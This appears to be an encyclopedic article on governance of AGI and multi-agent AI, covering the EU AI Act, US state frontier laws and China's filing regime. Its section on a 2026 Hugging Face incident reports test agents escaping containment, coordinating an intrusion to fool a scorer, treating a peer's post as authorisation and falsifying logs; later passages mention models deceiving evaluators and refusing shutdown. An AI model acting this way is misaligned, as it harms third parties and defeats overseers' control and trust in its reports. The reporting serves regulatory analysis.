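# Governance frameworks for artificial general intelligence and multi-agent AI systems

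## What a framework for general AI and interacting agents has to settle

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches human ability across a broad range of cognitive tasks. The rules that bear on it have mostly grown out of laws for general-purpose AI models, which underlie chatbots and coding tools. The European Commission's first draft of the EU AI Act, in April 2021, sorted AI by its use, with strict duties for software that screens job applicants but not for spam filters. Negotiators later added duties for the makers of the models themselves, and settled the design in December 2023 (Uuk, 2026, *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters*). California, New York and Illinois have since passed laws on frontier models, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of their time. The US Congress has many bills but, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia,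 Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), no consensus on which ideas should become law. There are also draft treaties and schemes for identifying AI agents.

### The terms

A simple example of AGI would be a single system that could keep a firm's books, draft its contracts and learn unfamiliar software about as well as a competent employee. Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, describes AGI as able to do pretty much any cognitive task that people can. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) quotes this definition and rejects it, partly because it leaves out physical skills such as walking. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Fortune (2026) reports that in September 2026 the company's president, Greg Brockman, said it was reasonable to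 call its new model, GPT-6 Astra, the first AGI. One researcher replied in Information Age that no definition is stable enough to judge the claim against. There is no agreed legal definition either.

Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds human ability across most domains. *Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026) uses a milder definition, covering AI agents that generally outperform humans at cognitive tasks and economically valuable activities. Definitions in legal drafts vary much more. A US bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced in September 2026 would cover systems that "match or exceed" human performance, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), limits the term to AI that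 could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. A system that could do better research than any pharmaceutical company and negotiate better than its lawyers would count as superintelligent under the bill but probably not under the treaty.

An agent is an AI system that plans and takes actions with tools or accounts, with limited human direction. For example, software with a travel budget and an email account is an agent if it compares flights, books one and emails the itinerary, but a chatbot that only suggests flights is not.

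A multi-agent system consists of two or more agents whose actions affect one another, whether or not one organisation runs them all. A simple example is a retailer's purchasing agent negotiating with a supplier's sales agent. Developers often use the term more narrowly, for agents that one company has set up to work together, and the difference matters below.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that a developer uses to train a model. According to a summary by METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, California's SB 53 applies to companies that train a model with more than 10^26 operations, and most of its duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. Ten thousand chips that each perform 10^15 useful operations a second would need a little under four months to reach that compute threshold. Compute is an imperfect proxy for capability,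 but lawmakers use it because a developer can calculate it before training starts, when there is no model yet to test. Larger training runs have also tended to produce more capable models, and their cost keeps universities and small firms out of the rule's reach.

### Four legal instruments

The most useful way to distinguish legal instruments for AI is by what they let a developer do before the state acts. Under registration, a developer can do nearly everything once it has entered itself, its model or its agent in an official record. New York's RAISE Act requires this kind of registration. Kwon and Casper (2026) point out in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that the record reveals little, because it identifies developers but not the systems they run internally.

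An evaluation duty requires a developer to test a model for dangerous abilities or weak safeguards, after which the developer may go ahead. The EU AI Act puts this duty on providers of the most capable models, who must also attack their own models to find faults. A bad result does not by itself stop the developer from going ahead, so someone needs a separate power to intervene.

Under a licensing system, a developer cannot proceed until the state approves. For example, a US company cannot sell a new drug before the Food and Drug Administration approves it. Kwon and Casper add that the agency receives trial protocols and results before and during testing, so it learns about the drug long before it reaches a pharmacy.

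Under a prohibition, developers cannot apply for approval. The Sanders bill would permanently ban superintelligence. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* reports that the bill's announcement cited the incident described below.

Actual schemes mix these. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US House, would license private assessors rather than models, and would let the commerce secretary suspend a company's AI development if there is an "imminent catastrophic risk". The US government's current review of models before release is voluntary, and The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026) notes that it expressly disclaims any advance approval, so it is none of the four.

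### The Hugging Face incident

On July 8, 2026, OpenAI began cybersecurity tests on several of its models using ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks. In each task, an agent must exploit a software flaw to retrieve a hidden answer called a flag. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and intended each to work alone, without internet access. To measure the models' full ability, it left off some of the safeguards used in its public products. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal research model that the company never planned to release was mainly responsible for the incident. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released on July 9, also took part.

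The agents found that they could leave notes for one another in an internal store of software packages, and they turned it into a message board. Flaws in the store also let them reach the internet. Two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, later counted roughly 1,200 agents exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files by July 13 (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). About 700 of those agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They ran code on its servers, took credentials and obtained some private data.

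The agents did coordinate, though messily. One agent, which had named itself PHASEONE[big], handed out about a tenth of all assignments on the board during its active periods. Some agents recruited others for experiments that would probably make the recruit fail its own task but teach the other agents something useful. One agent paused because it reasoned that it should not harm real infrastructure without authorisation. A second agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated the post as authorisation. A few agents read the board, called the activity unethical and left. But of the 533 agents active on the board once the attack had picked up, over 90% quickly joined it.

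Wijk and colleagues found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how an automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI's first statement (2026) had said that the models were after test solutions, but Wijk and colleagues found that the agents had worked out how to produce the flags within hours of setting up the board. The agents believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained each flag. OpenAI's version made no such check, so they gained nothing from the intrusion. Impossible tasks seem to have driven much of this behavior. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

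In late May, an OpenAI team noticed an agent using a message board and forbidden internet access, but the people who handled an outage in early July did not understand what that meant. Hugging Face announced the break-in on July 16. OpenAI's own alarm went off on July 19, and two days later the company said publicly that the agents were its own. It published a technical report on August 26, the same day as the METR and Redwood analysis. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that OpenAI's report omits the exact prompt the agents received.

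Organisations besides OpenAI also reported containment failures that summer. Anthropic disclosed on July 30 that three of its Claude models had breached real organisations during security tests, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026). LawAI, the Institute for Law & AI, lists Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute among those that announced such failures.

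### What rules about released, single models miss

It is doubtful whether any US state law required OpenAI to report all this. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) concludes that the laws of California, New York and Illinois arguably did not apply. These laws share one definition of a "critical safety incident", and three of its four categories require actual harm. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the episode "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

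They wrote in July, before anyone outside knew whether the agents had concealed what they had done. The August findings make the deception part easier to meet, because Wijk and colleagues found small falsifications of the agents' recorded actions in roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. But where the agents explained themselves, they were trying to trick an automated scorer and gave no sign of targeting human staff. The clause about catastrophic risk is also as hard to apply as before, so the July conclusion still looks about right.

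OpenAI reported the incident to the European Commission's AI Office. On the usual reading, the EU law's duties apply to models on the EU market, and Maarten Herbosch argues in LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the involvement of GPT-5.6 Sol gave the more natural ground for a report. The internal model could not have triggered the duty on its own. Without Sol's involvement, the same break-in, led by the same internal model, might not have been reported to the regulator.

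Testing the finished product would not have given much warning either. After the incident, OpenAI measured how readily a model attacks infrastructure during ExploitGym and found that the tendency can fall more than a hundredfold under ChatGPT's production set-up and instructions. An inspector who examined only the public product could have seen a system far less prone to such attacks than the one that reached Hugging Face. Kwon and Casper had described the general problem in January 2026: companies run models in-house with fewer safeguards and wider access than any customer gets. They found that the California and New York laws mention internal use but leave key terms such as "extensively" undefined. The proposed federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act has no means of enforcement against a system that never leaves the company.

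Group behaviour is a separate gap. Wijk and colleagues judge that the board reached milestones that even very long-lived agents of similar ability probably would not have reached alone. A benchmark score for one agent working alone, which is what OpenAI had set out to measure, is therefore a lower bound on what a group of such agents can do. OpenAI believes the habit of seeking out other agents carried over from training in which it did allow them to communicate, so nobody had to enable it for these tests.

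This was arguably a familiar kind of security failure that calls for no new category of law. OpenAI had monitors that read its models' reasoning but did not run them on these tests. It estimates that its current system would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. A simple duty to monitor internal runs might have been enough in July, but it would help much less where the agents belong to several companies and no one can see what all of them are doing.

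### Seven questions

To deal with an event like this one, a framework needs an answer to each of the following.

1. What triggers it? The trigger can be compute, revenue, a tested capability or an event. Compute gives no clear answer for July, because public data do not confirm whether the lead model crossed California's line of 10^26 operations, as LawAI points out in its proposals for amending SB 53.

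2. What does it regulate: the model, the developer, the agent, the deployment or the network? The incident involved at least two models, about 1,200 agents, one developer and a message board that no human had designed. LawAI would attach California's reporting duty to the developer, whichever of its models is involved. That is tidy as long as a single company runs all the agents.

3. What is due before training, before internal use and before release? The events of 2026 touched all three stages. An agent left the first note for others during a training run on May 12, the attack grew out of internal testing, and Sol's release fell in the middle of it.

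4. Who checks? The METR and Redwood investigators spent six days at OpenAI, took no payment and read over a thousand transcripts. They were there by agreement, though, and OpenAI could redact non-public information from what they published. The EU's AI Office can demand documents from providers of general-purpose models, and sent its first formal requests on August 29, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

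5. Who can refuse? After the outage in early July, OpenAI repaired its systems and resumed the tests on its own judgment. A power to halt something already under way is weaker than a power to refuse it beforehand, since whoever holds it must first find out that there is something to halt. OpenAI itself took about a week to find out.

6. What follows an incident? A report under SB 53 need contain only the date, the reason the incident qualifies, whether it involved internal use and a short description. Almost nothing in the account above would have reached California that way. Asking for more has a cost, however. Arnold and Llerena warn that if reporting duties arise only from a company's risk assessments, and the law sets no minimum for those, the company has a reason to assess less.

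7. How does it work across borders? The agents took credentials from Hugging Face servers in four regions. Herbosch also mentions a June 2026 breach of an Australian government health portal, which OpenAI has not said whether it reported to the AI Office. The EU AI Act does allow the Commission to share confidential information with other countries under agreements. Refusal is harder to share than information: a developer that one country turns down may still be free to train the same model in another.

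## The EU AI Act's rules for the most capable general-purpose models

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, regulates "general-purpose AI models" and adds stricter rules for those that could cause harm on a large scale. The main trigger for the stricter rules is the amount of compute used to train the model. A developer that exceeds the threshold takes on extra duties but does not need permission. The Act does not mention AGI, so the developer of a human-level system would come under it by the same route as the developer of a chatbot model.

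### How a model comes under the stricter rules

Article 3 of the Act defines a general-purpose model as one that shows significant generality, can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and can be built into many other products. That leaves a lot to judgment, so the Commission's July 2025 guidelines add a rule of thumb. A model probably qualifies if training it took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. A model that only transcribes speech would not qualify even if its training exceeded that figure, because it performs only one task.

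The stricter tier is for models with "systemic risk", which are those whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Article 51 presumes this of any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The ten thousand chips that would take almost four months to reach California's threshold would pass the EU's in under twelve days. A model below the EU's threshold can still be in the tier.

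A provider, meaning the company that develops a model and puts it on the market, must notify the Commission within two weeks after the model's training compute crosses 10^25 floating-point operations or after the company learns that it will. The deadline can therefore fall before training ends. With the notification, the provider may argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, for example by submitting benchmark results that show it performs well below the leading models. If the Commission rejects the argument, the model stays in the stricter tier.

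The Commission can also designate a model below the 10^25 threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's Scientific Panel of independent experts. Annex XIII lists the criteria, which include the size of the training data, benchmark results and the number of users. The Commission can presume a wide reach once a model has 10,000 registered business users in the EU. The model's autonomy and the tools it can use are also criteria, and they matter most for agents, because a fairly modest model can do much more damage if it has access to a bank account and a web browser. The provider of a designated model can ask for a reassessment after six months.

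### What providers must do

All providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, inform companies that build on the model about its abilities and limits, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Article 55 adds four duties for models with systemic risk. The provider must:

- evaluate the model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses;
- assess and reduce systemic risks;
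- track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models;
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack.

The risks include chemical and biological incidents, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. Releasing a model under an open licence does not remove these duties, as Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) notes. The duties have applied to new models since August 2, 2025. Models already on the market by then have until August 2, 2027 to comply, according to official answers from the European Commission (2025). So two models from the same company can be under different rules for now.

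### The Code of Practice

Article 55 is short, and most of the detail is in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the EU published on July 10, 2025. Signing is voluntary. A provider that follows the Code can use it to show that it complies with the Act, while one that does not sign must show this some other way. The European Audiovisual Observatory's *Early application of the AI Act* counts more than 25 signatories and reports that signing brings them less paperwork and more legal certainty. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral have signed.

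The Code was supposed to be a stopgap until Europe's standards bodies wrote formal technical standards. Fernández Ashman and Bieńkiewicz (2025), in *A Wake-Up Call for Governance of Multi-Agent AI Interactions*, expected those standards by 2027. But the Commission has decided to try the Code first, and Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU’s wait-and-see approach leaves standards for AI models up in the air*, reports that companies may wait until at least 2030 for the standards. For the next few years, the Code will largely define what the law requires, even though it is voluntary.

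The Code's safety and security chapter deals with agents in two places. The first is a list of "propensities", or behavioural tendencies, that signatories consider as possible sources of systemic risk. They include misalignment with human intent, lawlessness, resistance to having goals changed, and power-seeking. The list also covers collusion, miscoordination and conflict with other AI systems. Fernández Ashman and Bieńkiewicz of the Cooperative AI Foundation call the Code the first governance framework to acknowledge the risks of agents interacting.

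The second is a list of safety mitigations. It includes familiar measures, such as filtering training data and releasing a model in stages, and techniques for "safe ecosystems of AI agents", such as model identifiers, special communication protocols and incident monitoring tools. These are examples, and signatories can choose other measures. The Code does not specify how to test for collusion or which results would justify holding back a release.

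The Code is much more precise about incident reports. A signatory has two days to make a first report of a serious disruption to critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach involving its model and ten days for a death. Each period starts when the company becomes aware of its model's likely involvement. If that happened with OpenAI's own alarm on July 19, the company had until July 24 to report the Hugging Face breach. But such a deadline does little when a company misses earlier warning signs, as OpenAI did.

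### Agents from several providers

The EU AI Act assumes that each provider can assess the risks within its own control. In *Operationalizing the EU AI Act for Multi-Agent AI Systems*, a policy brief for Mila, the Quebec AI institute, Nugteren's central criticism is that this assumption fails once agents from different companies work together. A provider can test its own model for a tendency to collude, but it cannot observe behaviour that appears only when the model interacts with another company's.

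Nugteren's main experimental evidence is a 2024 study by Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt. They combined Claude 3 Opus and Llama 2 70B and got vulnerable software in 43% of cases, compared with under 3% for either model alone. The study was about misuse, in which an adversary splits a harmful job into pieces and gives each model pieces it can do and won't refuse, but Nugteren treats the result as a failure that comes purely from interaction. The study is good evidence that testing models one at a time can miss a danger, but much weaker evidence that two companies' agents would cause harm with nobody trying to make them.

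The legal problem does not depend on that experiment. Article 9 requires providers of high-risk systems (the Act's term for AI in certain sensitive uses) to analyse reasonably foreseeable risks. No company can test its agent against every possible partner, but common protocols exist to connect agents, so it is getting harder to claim that meeting other agents is unforeseeable. Nugteren proposes testing some typical situations, such as competitive pressure, conflicting instructions and partners with different goals. Model providers would have to state where they had done no multi-agent testing. The companies that deploy agents would do most of the testing in their own set-ups, since only they can see those set-ups.

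After release, each company and authority has only part of the record. Article 72 requires providers of high-risk systems to analyse how their systems interact with others, but it has no mechanism for pooling their findings. A model's provider reports incidents to the AI Office, while the provider of a high-risk system built on that model reports them to a national authority. Suppose a bank's lending agent and a credit agency's data agent, built by different firms on different models, together start rejecting creditworthy applicants. Up to four companies might each file a report, or decide that nothing of theirs had malfunctioned, and no authority would receive a full record of the exchange between the agents.

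Even with a record of the whole exchange, finding the cause of a failure is hard. Nugteren cites a 2025 study by Zhang and colleagues in which the best automated method identified the agent responsible for a failed task 53.5% of the time, and the exact step only 14.2% of the time. Human experts needed over 30 hours to label the logs and were unsure about 15–30% of cases. She wants the AI Office to set up joint investigations across providers and a channel for researchers and users to report suspected incidents. She also accepts that some problems belong elsewhere. For example, competition law may be better suited to dealing with agents that fix prices.

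### The high-risk rules and the EU database

The Act's other main set of rules depends on what an AI system is for. A system is high-risk if it is a safety component of certain products or serves one of the purposes in Annex III, which include recruitment, education and health insurance. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, arrange for human oversight and monitor the system after sale. An agent that screens job applicants would normally be high-risk, but one that books flights would not, however capable or autonomous it was.

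A general-purpose agent can also become high-risk because of how a customer uses it. Under Article 25, an employer that uses an ordinary office agent to rank job applicants can become the legal provider of a high-risk system, with all of a provider's duties. Splitting the job among several agents would not avoid those duties. Nugteren reports that the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 treat linked components that together serve a high-risk purpose as a single system. She supports this but notes that it does not cover agents under separate control when no single set-up has a high-risk purpose.

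One proposed fix, from Yousefi and colleagues, is to count any highly autonomous system as high-risk, whatever its field. The Commission can add categories to Annex III without a new law. Nugteren thinks the proposal deserves serious consideration but would also look at whether the agent starts actions unprompted and which tools it has. Her refinement seems right, because an autonomous agent that can only query a search engine hardly needs the same treatment as one that can move money.

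The EU database covers high-risk systems. Article 49 requires a provider to register itself and its system there before putting an Annex III system on the market, with some exceptions, such as critical infrastructure systems, which go into national registers. Each entry describes a product and its purpose but does not identify running agents, so a recruitment firm with a thousand copies of one screening agent would not need a thousand entries. The agents that attacked Hugging Face would not have appeared in the database because they were doing cybersecurity exercises, which is not an Annex III purpose.

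These rules, due in the summer of 2026, have also been postponed. On May 7, EU governments and members of the European Parliament agreed to move the date for Annex III systems to December 2, 2027. The date for AI in physical products such as medical devices moved to August 2028, according to in.gr's *Η Ευρωπαϊκή Ένωση απλοποίησε τον αυστηρότερο νόμο για την AI* (2026). The amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), followed on July 8. Its preamble attributes the postponement to delays in preparing technical standards and national oversight bodies.

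The amendments also narrow the scope by counting a system as a safety component only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property. Software that only improves performance or convenience does not qualify, even inside a regulated product. An agent that tunes a factory line for speed would probably fall outside this part of the rules.

### Enforcement since August 2026

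The Commission's powers over general-purpose models began on August 2, 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself and fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission can fine a provider just for refusing a request for information, as The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models* notes.

It is unclear whether the AI Office can keep a model off the market. The same article lists restricting market access among the new powers, but Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer at the firm William Fry, told MLex (2026) that the AI Office cannot do this and that fines are the most it can impose. Article 93 explains much of the disagreement. It lets the Commission "request" that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and a provider that ignores the request risks a fine. This is a real power, but it applies after release and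 depends on the fine being large enough to deter the provider. Scannell adds that a restriction might not matter much if people could still reach the model online.

Inspecting a model that is not sold in Europe is even harder. According to Boursorama's *L'Europe peut-elle vraiment protéger ses citoyens des dérives de l'IA?*, the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, got permission to test Anthropic's Mythos, whose distribution abroad the US government had restricted, only after months of negotiation.

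The Commission has so far used the mildest of its powers. By July 31 it was in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic (Foo, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*). In late August it sent information requests to more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen told TVN24 that about ten developers of the most advanced models were asked about safety, and about 20 companies about copyright and training data (*Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*). She confirmed that OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients.

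On November 6 the AI Office sent those two companies a second set of questions, this time about the incidents themselves. Virkkunen told ECO (*Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026) that both had filed incident reports, but that the Commission lacked an overall picture of how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe. The Commission had learned of some incidents from the press. She added that companies sometimes do not know what their own agents are doing.

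The reporting can be slow. For example, OpenAI agents took over a German website in the spring and turned it into a bulletin board for other agents. The Commission did not confirm until September 7 that it had a report from OpenAI, and it would not say exactly when the report had arrived, according to Reuters' *OpenAI has sent EU incident report on hijacked German website, Commission says*.

The companies replied on November 24, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages*. On December 4, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month, or possibly in January. The Commission has said only that it is assessing the replies, which was still its position on December 6, according to Stanciuc (2026), *EU 'currently assessing'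 OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. It has not found either company in breach.

### Does the Act cover testing before release?

A formal case would have to overcome Article 2, which exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. Both companies' agents escaped during tests. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reports that Scannell told Euronews the Act "very clearly" does not apply to such activity, and that it is "a bit of a stretch" to treat an escaped agent as one put into service. He thinks the drafters never imagined agents escaping from tests.

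Some who agree with his reading of the text think the result is terrible. Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, one of the Act's main architects, complained in the autumn that the law leaves Europeans unprotected from dangerous experiments. They want the gap closed, and they regret that the EU dropped plans to make AI providers liable for the damage they cause.

Commission officials have offered at least three arguments for why the Act applies anyway, and these vary a good deal in strength.

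One argument is that the exemption ends when the model escapes. An unnamed official told Euronews that the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing, but could do so once a model escapes and affects the EU market. Officials compare this to a virus escaping from a laboratory. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute similarly told MLex that the Act cannot leave a "regulatory black hole" around an experimental agent loose in the real world. Article 2 excludes testing in real-world conditions from the exemption, but Article 3 defines such testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, carried out to gather data. An accidental break-in does not fit that definition well. The argument makes sense as policy, but it would succeed only if a court read the purpose of the law generously.

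The Commission also told MLex that internal use might count as placing a model on the market, and that it would judge each case separately. The Act's preamble says that the duties for models do not apply to purely internal uses that are not essential to a product or service and do not affect people's rights, which suggests that other internal uses might be covered. However, the Act defines placing on the market as supplying a model on the EU market in the course of business, which is hard to apply to OpenAI's internal research model.

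The most promising argument, raised by Bloomberg's sources, is that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Article 55 requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks that may stem from a model's development, sale or use. This duty applies to providers of models on the EU market, and "development" presumably includes some work before release. As with the incident report, the Commission's case is strongest for GPT-5.6 Sol and would be much harder to make for the internal model. Timing is also a problem, because the duties already applied to new models in July but the power to fine did not begin until August 2.

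Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, wants the Commission to say how it interprets the exemption as soon as possible. He told MLex that judging incidents case by case "is not enough for legal certainty". He says the Act needs updating if the exemption covers agents that break out of a test.

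## China's requirement to file AI services before public release

In China, a company needs a filing number from the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), before it can offer a chatbot to the public. The requirement comes from the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which the CAC issued with six other government bodies in July 2023. The EU lets developers release a model without prior approval, but Chinese officials test a service first and can delay its release. They mainly look for forbidden content, though, and the Measures have no separate tier for very capable models.

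### Who has to file

The Measures apply to services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. Article 2 exempts companies and research institutions that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public there. A company could therefore train an AGI and use it in its own laboratories without filing anything under the Measures.

Article 17 requires a security assessment and a filing from services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". In practice, this generally covers every public chatbot and image generator, and perhaps some products for businesses, according to Bit Wise's *SB 1047 with socialist characteristics*, an article for the newsletter ChinaTalk based on interviews with Chinese lawyers in 2024.

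There are two filings. The older one, the algorithm filing, dates from 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms, which let companies submit it up to ten working days after launch. Bit Wise's sources called it largely a formality. The generative AI filing is much harder. Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026), lawyers at Fangda Partners, confirm in *Cybersecurity 2026* that generative products still need both.

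A company that builds on another company's filed model only has to register its service, which is less demanding than filing. For example, a travel firm that runs its booking assistant on a filed Alibaba model would register the assistant with the CAC's local office, without submitting a safety assessment report. The lighter requirement is sensible for chatbots because officials have already tested the underlying model. It makes less sense for agents, because a booking assistant with access to a payment account can do damage that the same model could not do in a chat window.

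Digital Policy Alert's *Published CAC Domestic Generative AI Services Filing List* reports 302 filed services and 105 registered applications at the end of 2024. ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026) reports 1,245 filed services and 955 registered applications by the end of October 2026. One company can file several services, so these figures are not counts of models or companies.

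### From application to filing number

A guide from Guangzhou's city government describes the process for a full filing:

1. The company contacts the CAC's provincial office and gets a filing form.
2. It assesses its own service and prepares the documents. They include a safety assessment report, the user agreement, the privacy policy, the rules for labelling training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions.
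3. It gives the provincial office test accounts, some with its additional content controls switched on and some without.
4. The provincial office checks the documents and tests the service. If it is not satisfied, the company has to revise the documents or adjust the model and submit again.
5. The provincial office sends the application to the national CAC, which reviews the documents and the technology a second time. A company that fails here has to start again.
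6. If the service passes, the CAC issues a filing number and publishes it.

The accounts without content controls are a good idea because they let a Chinese reviewer compare a service with and without its outer filters. OpenAI's measurements after the Hugging Face incident showed how much safer a model can look in its production set-up than in internal tests. However, even the unfiltered account may differ greatly from the set-up that the company's own researchers use.

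Live products must prominently display the model's name and its filing or registration number, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China announced registered generative AI service information* (2026). Foreign companies go through the same process. Apple completed its filing for Apple Intelligence on July 8, 2026, and in late September the Chinese records for the iPhone 15 Pro and later models began listing the filing numbers of the AI on those phones, according to ITHome's *苹果 iPhone 15 Pro 及后续机型国行版备案大模型编号* (2026).

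### Is it a licence?

Scholars have disagreed about whether the filing requirement amounts to licensing. Bit Wise quotes Angela Huyue Zhang, who reported that lawyers had observed many firms now merely registering their security assessments with local CAC offices, without needing a licence. Matt Sheehan argued that regulators had turned registration into something closer to licensing by withholding acceptance until they were satisfied with a model.

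The evidence favours Sheehan. The lawyers Bit Wise interviewed described repeated rounds of testing and fine-tuning before release, and under the Guangzhou guide a company gets a filing number only after passing two reviews. One lawyer said it is not really possible to fail, because a company can always adjust its model and try again. But the company cannot launch until it passes, so the filing works as a licence for public release.

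The CAC publishes only successful filings, so nobody outside the government knows how often officials reject companies. The news outlet 36Kr estimated in May 2024 that China had 305 models, about 45% of which had filed successfully. The rest had not necessarily been rejected, since 60 of the 305 came from academic institutions, which may never have planned a public launch.

Companies that skip filing risk enforcement. A national campaign in 2025 targeted unfiled models, among other things, and by June platforms in Shanghai had taken down more than 2,700 non-compliant agents, according to Mondaq's *2025年中国人工智能治理的关键进展*. Most of these were probably customised chatbots, which Chinese platforms also call agents. The first phase of a similar campaign in 2026 dealt with more than 14,000 AI products, according to the July digest of the law firm Merits & Tree.

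### What the tests measure

The testing method comes from *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard that supports the filing process. The State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China issued it in April 2025, and it took effect that November. A company needs three sets of test questions and must update them at least monthly.

| Question set | Minimum size | Minimum sample | Required result |
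|---|---|---|---|
| Questions that may draw out harmful content | 2,000 | 1,000 checked by people and 1,000 by software | At least 90% of answers acceptable in each check |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | Refuses no more than 5% |

The last set stops a company from passing with a model that refuses to answer any sensitive question. It must include questions about China's political system, history and heroic martyrs.

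An answer is acceptable if it contains none of 31 listed risks. Eight of these are violations of "socialist core values", including incitement to subvert state power, separatism, pornography and harmful false information. Nine are kinds of discrimination. Five are commercial violations, such as disclosing trade secrets, and seven are harms to other people's rights, such as defamation. The last two, which apply to sensitive services such as medical advice, are inaccurate answers and unhelpful answers.

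None of the 31 risks in the standard concerns loss of control, so a company does not have to test whether its model evades monitoring, breaks into computers or resists being shut down. Biological and chemical weapons are not on the list either, although a reviewer could probably count instructions for making one as promoting terrorism or as content prohibited by other laws. The standard requires companies to check the model for backdoors, audit their code and keep the training environment separate from the one that serves users. These precautions are useful, but they are mostly meant to protect the model and its data from outsiders.

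The pass mark would also be far too low for catastrophic risks. A model can give 100 unacceptable answers out of 1,000 and still pass, and no single risk has its own pass mark. The standard requires at least 50 questions on each of the political and discrimination risks, which is 2.5% of a 2,000-question set. A model could therefore fail every question on one of these risks and still reach 90% overall. That may be tolerable for offensive remarks, but even one accurate answer on how to make a pathogen could be too many.

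The test consists entirely of questions, but the danger from an agent lies mostly in what it does with its tools. Such a test would have given no warning of the Hugging Face attack.

CAC reviewers may test for more than the standard requires. There was no official account of their tests when Bit Wise looked into them, but everyone it interviewed agreed that content was the top priority.

China's rules on incidents are broader. Mondaq describes 2025 measures that give most network operators four hours to report cybersecurity incidents above a certain severity to the provincial CAC office, far less time than the EU's Code of Practice allows. A separate guide for generative AI services covers large data leaks and serious violations of socialist core values. It calls for an immediate report if five such incidents occur within 24 hours, more than 10,000 users are affected or society could be harmed.

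### The AI Safety Governance Framework

The AI Safety Governance Framework gives much more attention to loss of control. China's national cybersecurity standards committee published version 3.0 on September 14, 2026, under the CAC's guidance. OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고* (2026) reports that this version contains real cases of models that deceived their evaluators and refused to shut down. The framework also introduces five grades of risk and treats agents as a separate risk category. An appendix recommends giving each agent a unique identity and as few permissions as possible, requiring human approval for high-risk operations, and revoking an agent's credentials when it is retired.

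The Framework is not binding. According to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), its purpose is to build consensus and improve the ability to prevent risks. PTI's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026) reports that a foreign ministry spokesman cited it the next day while calling for safeguards to stop AI "getting out of control", but described its contents as recommendations.

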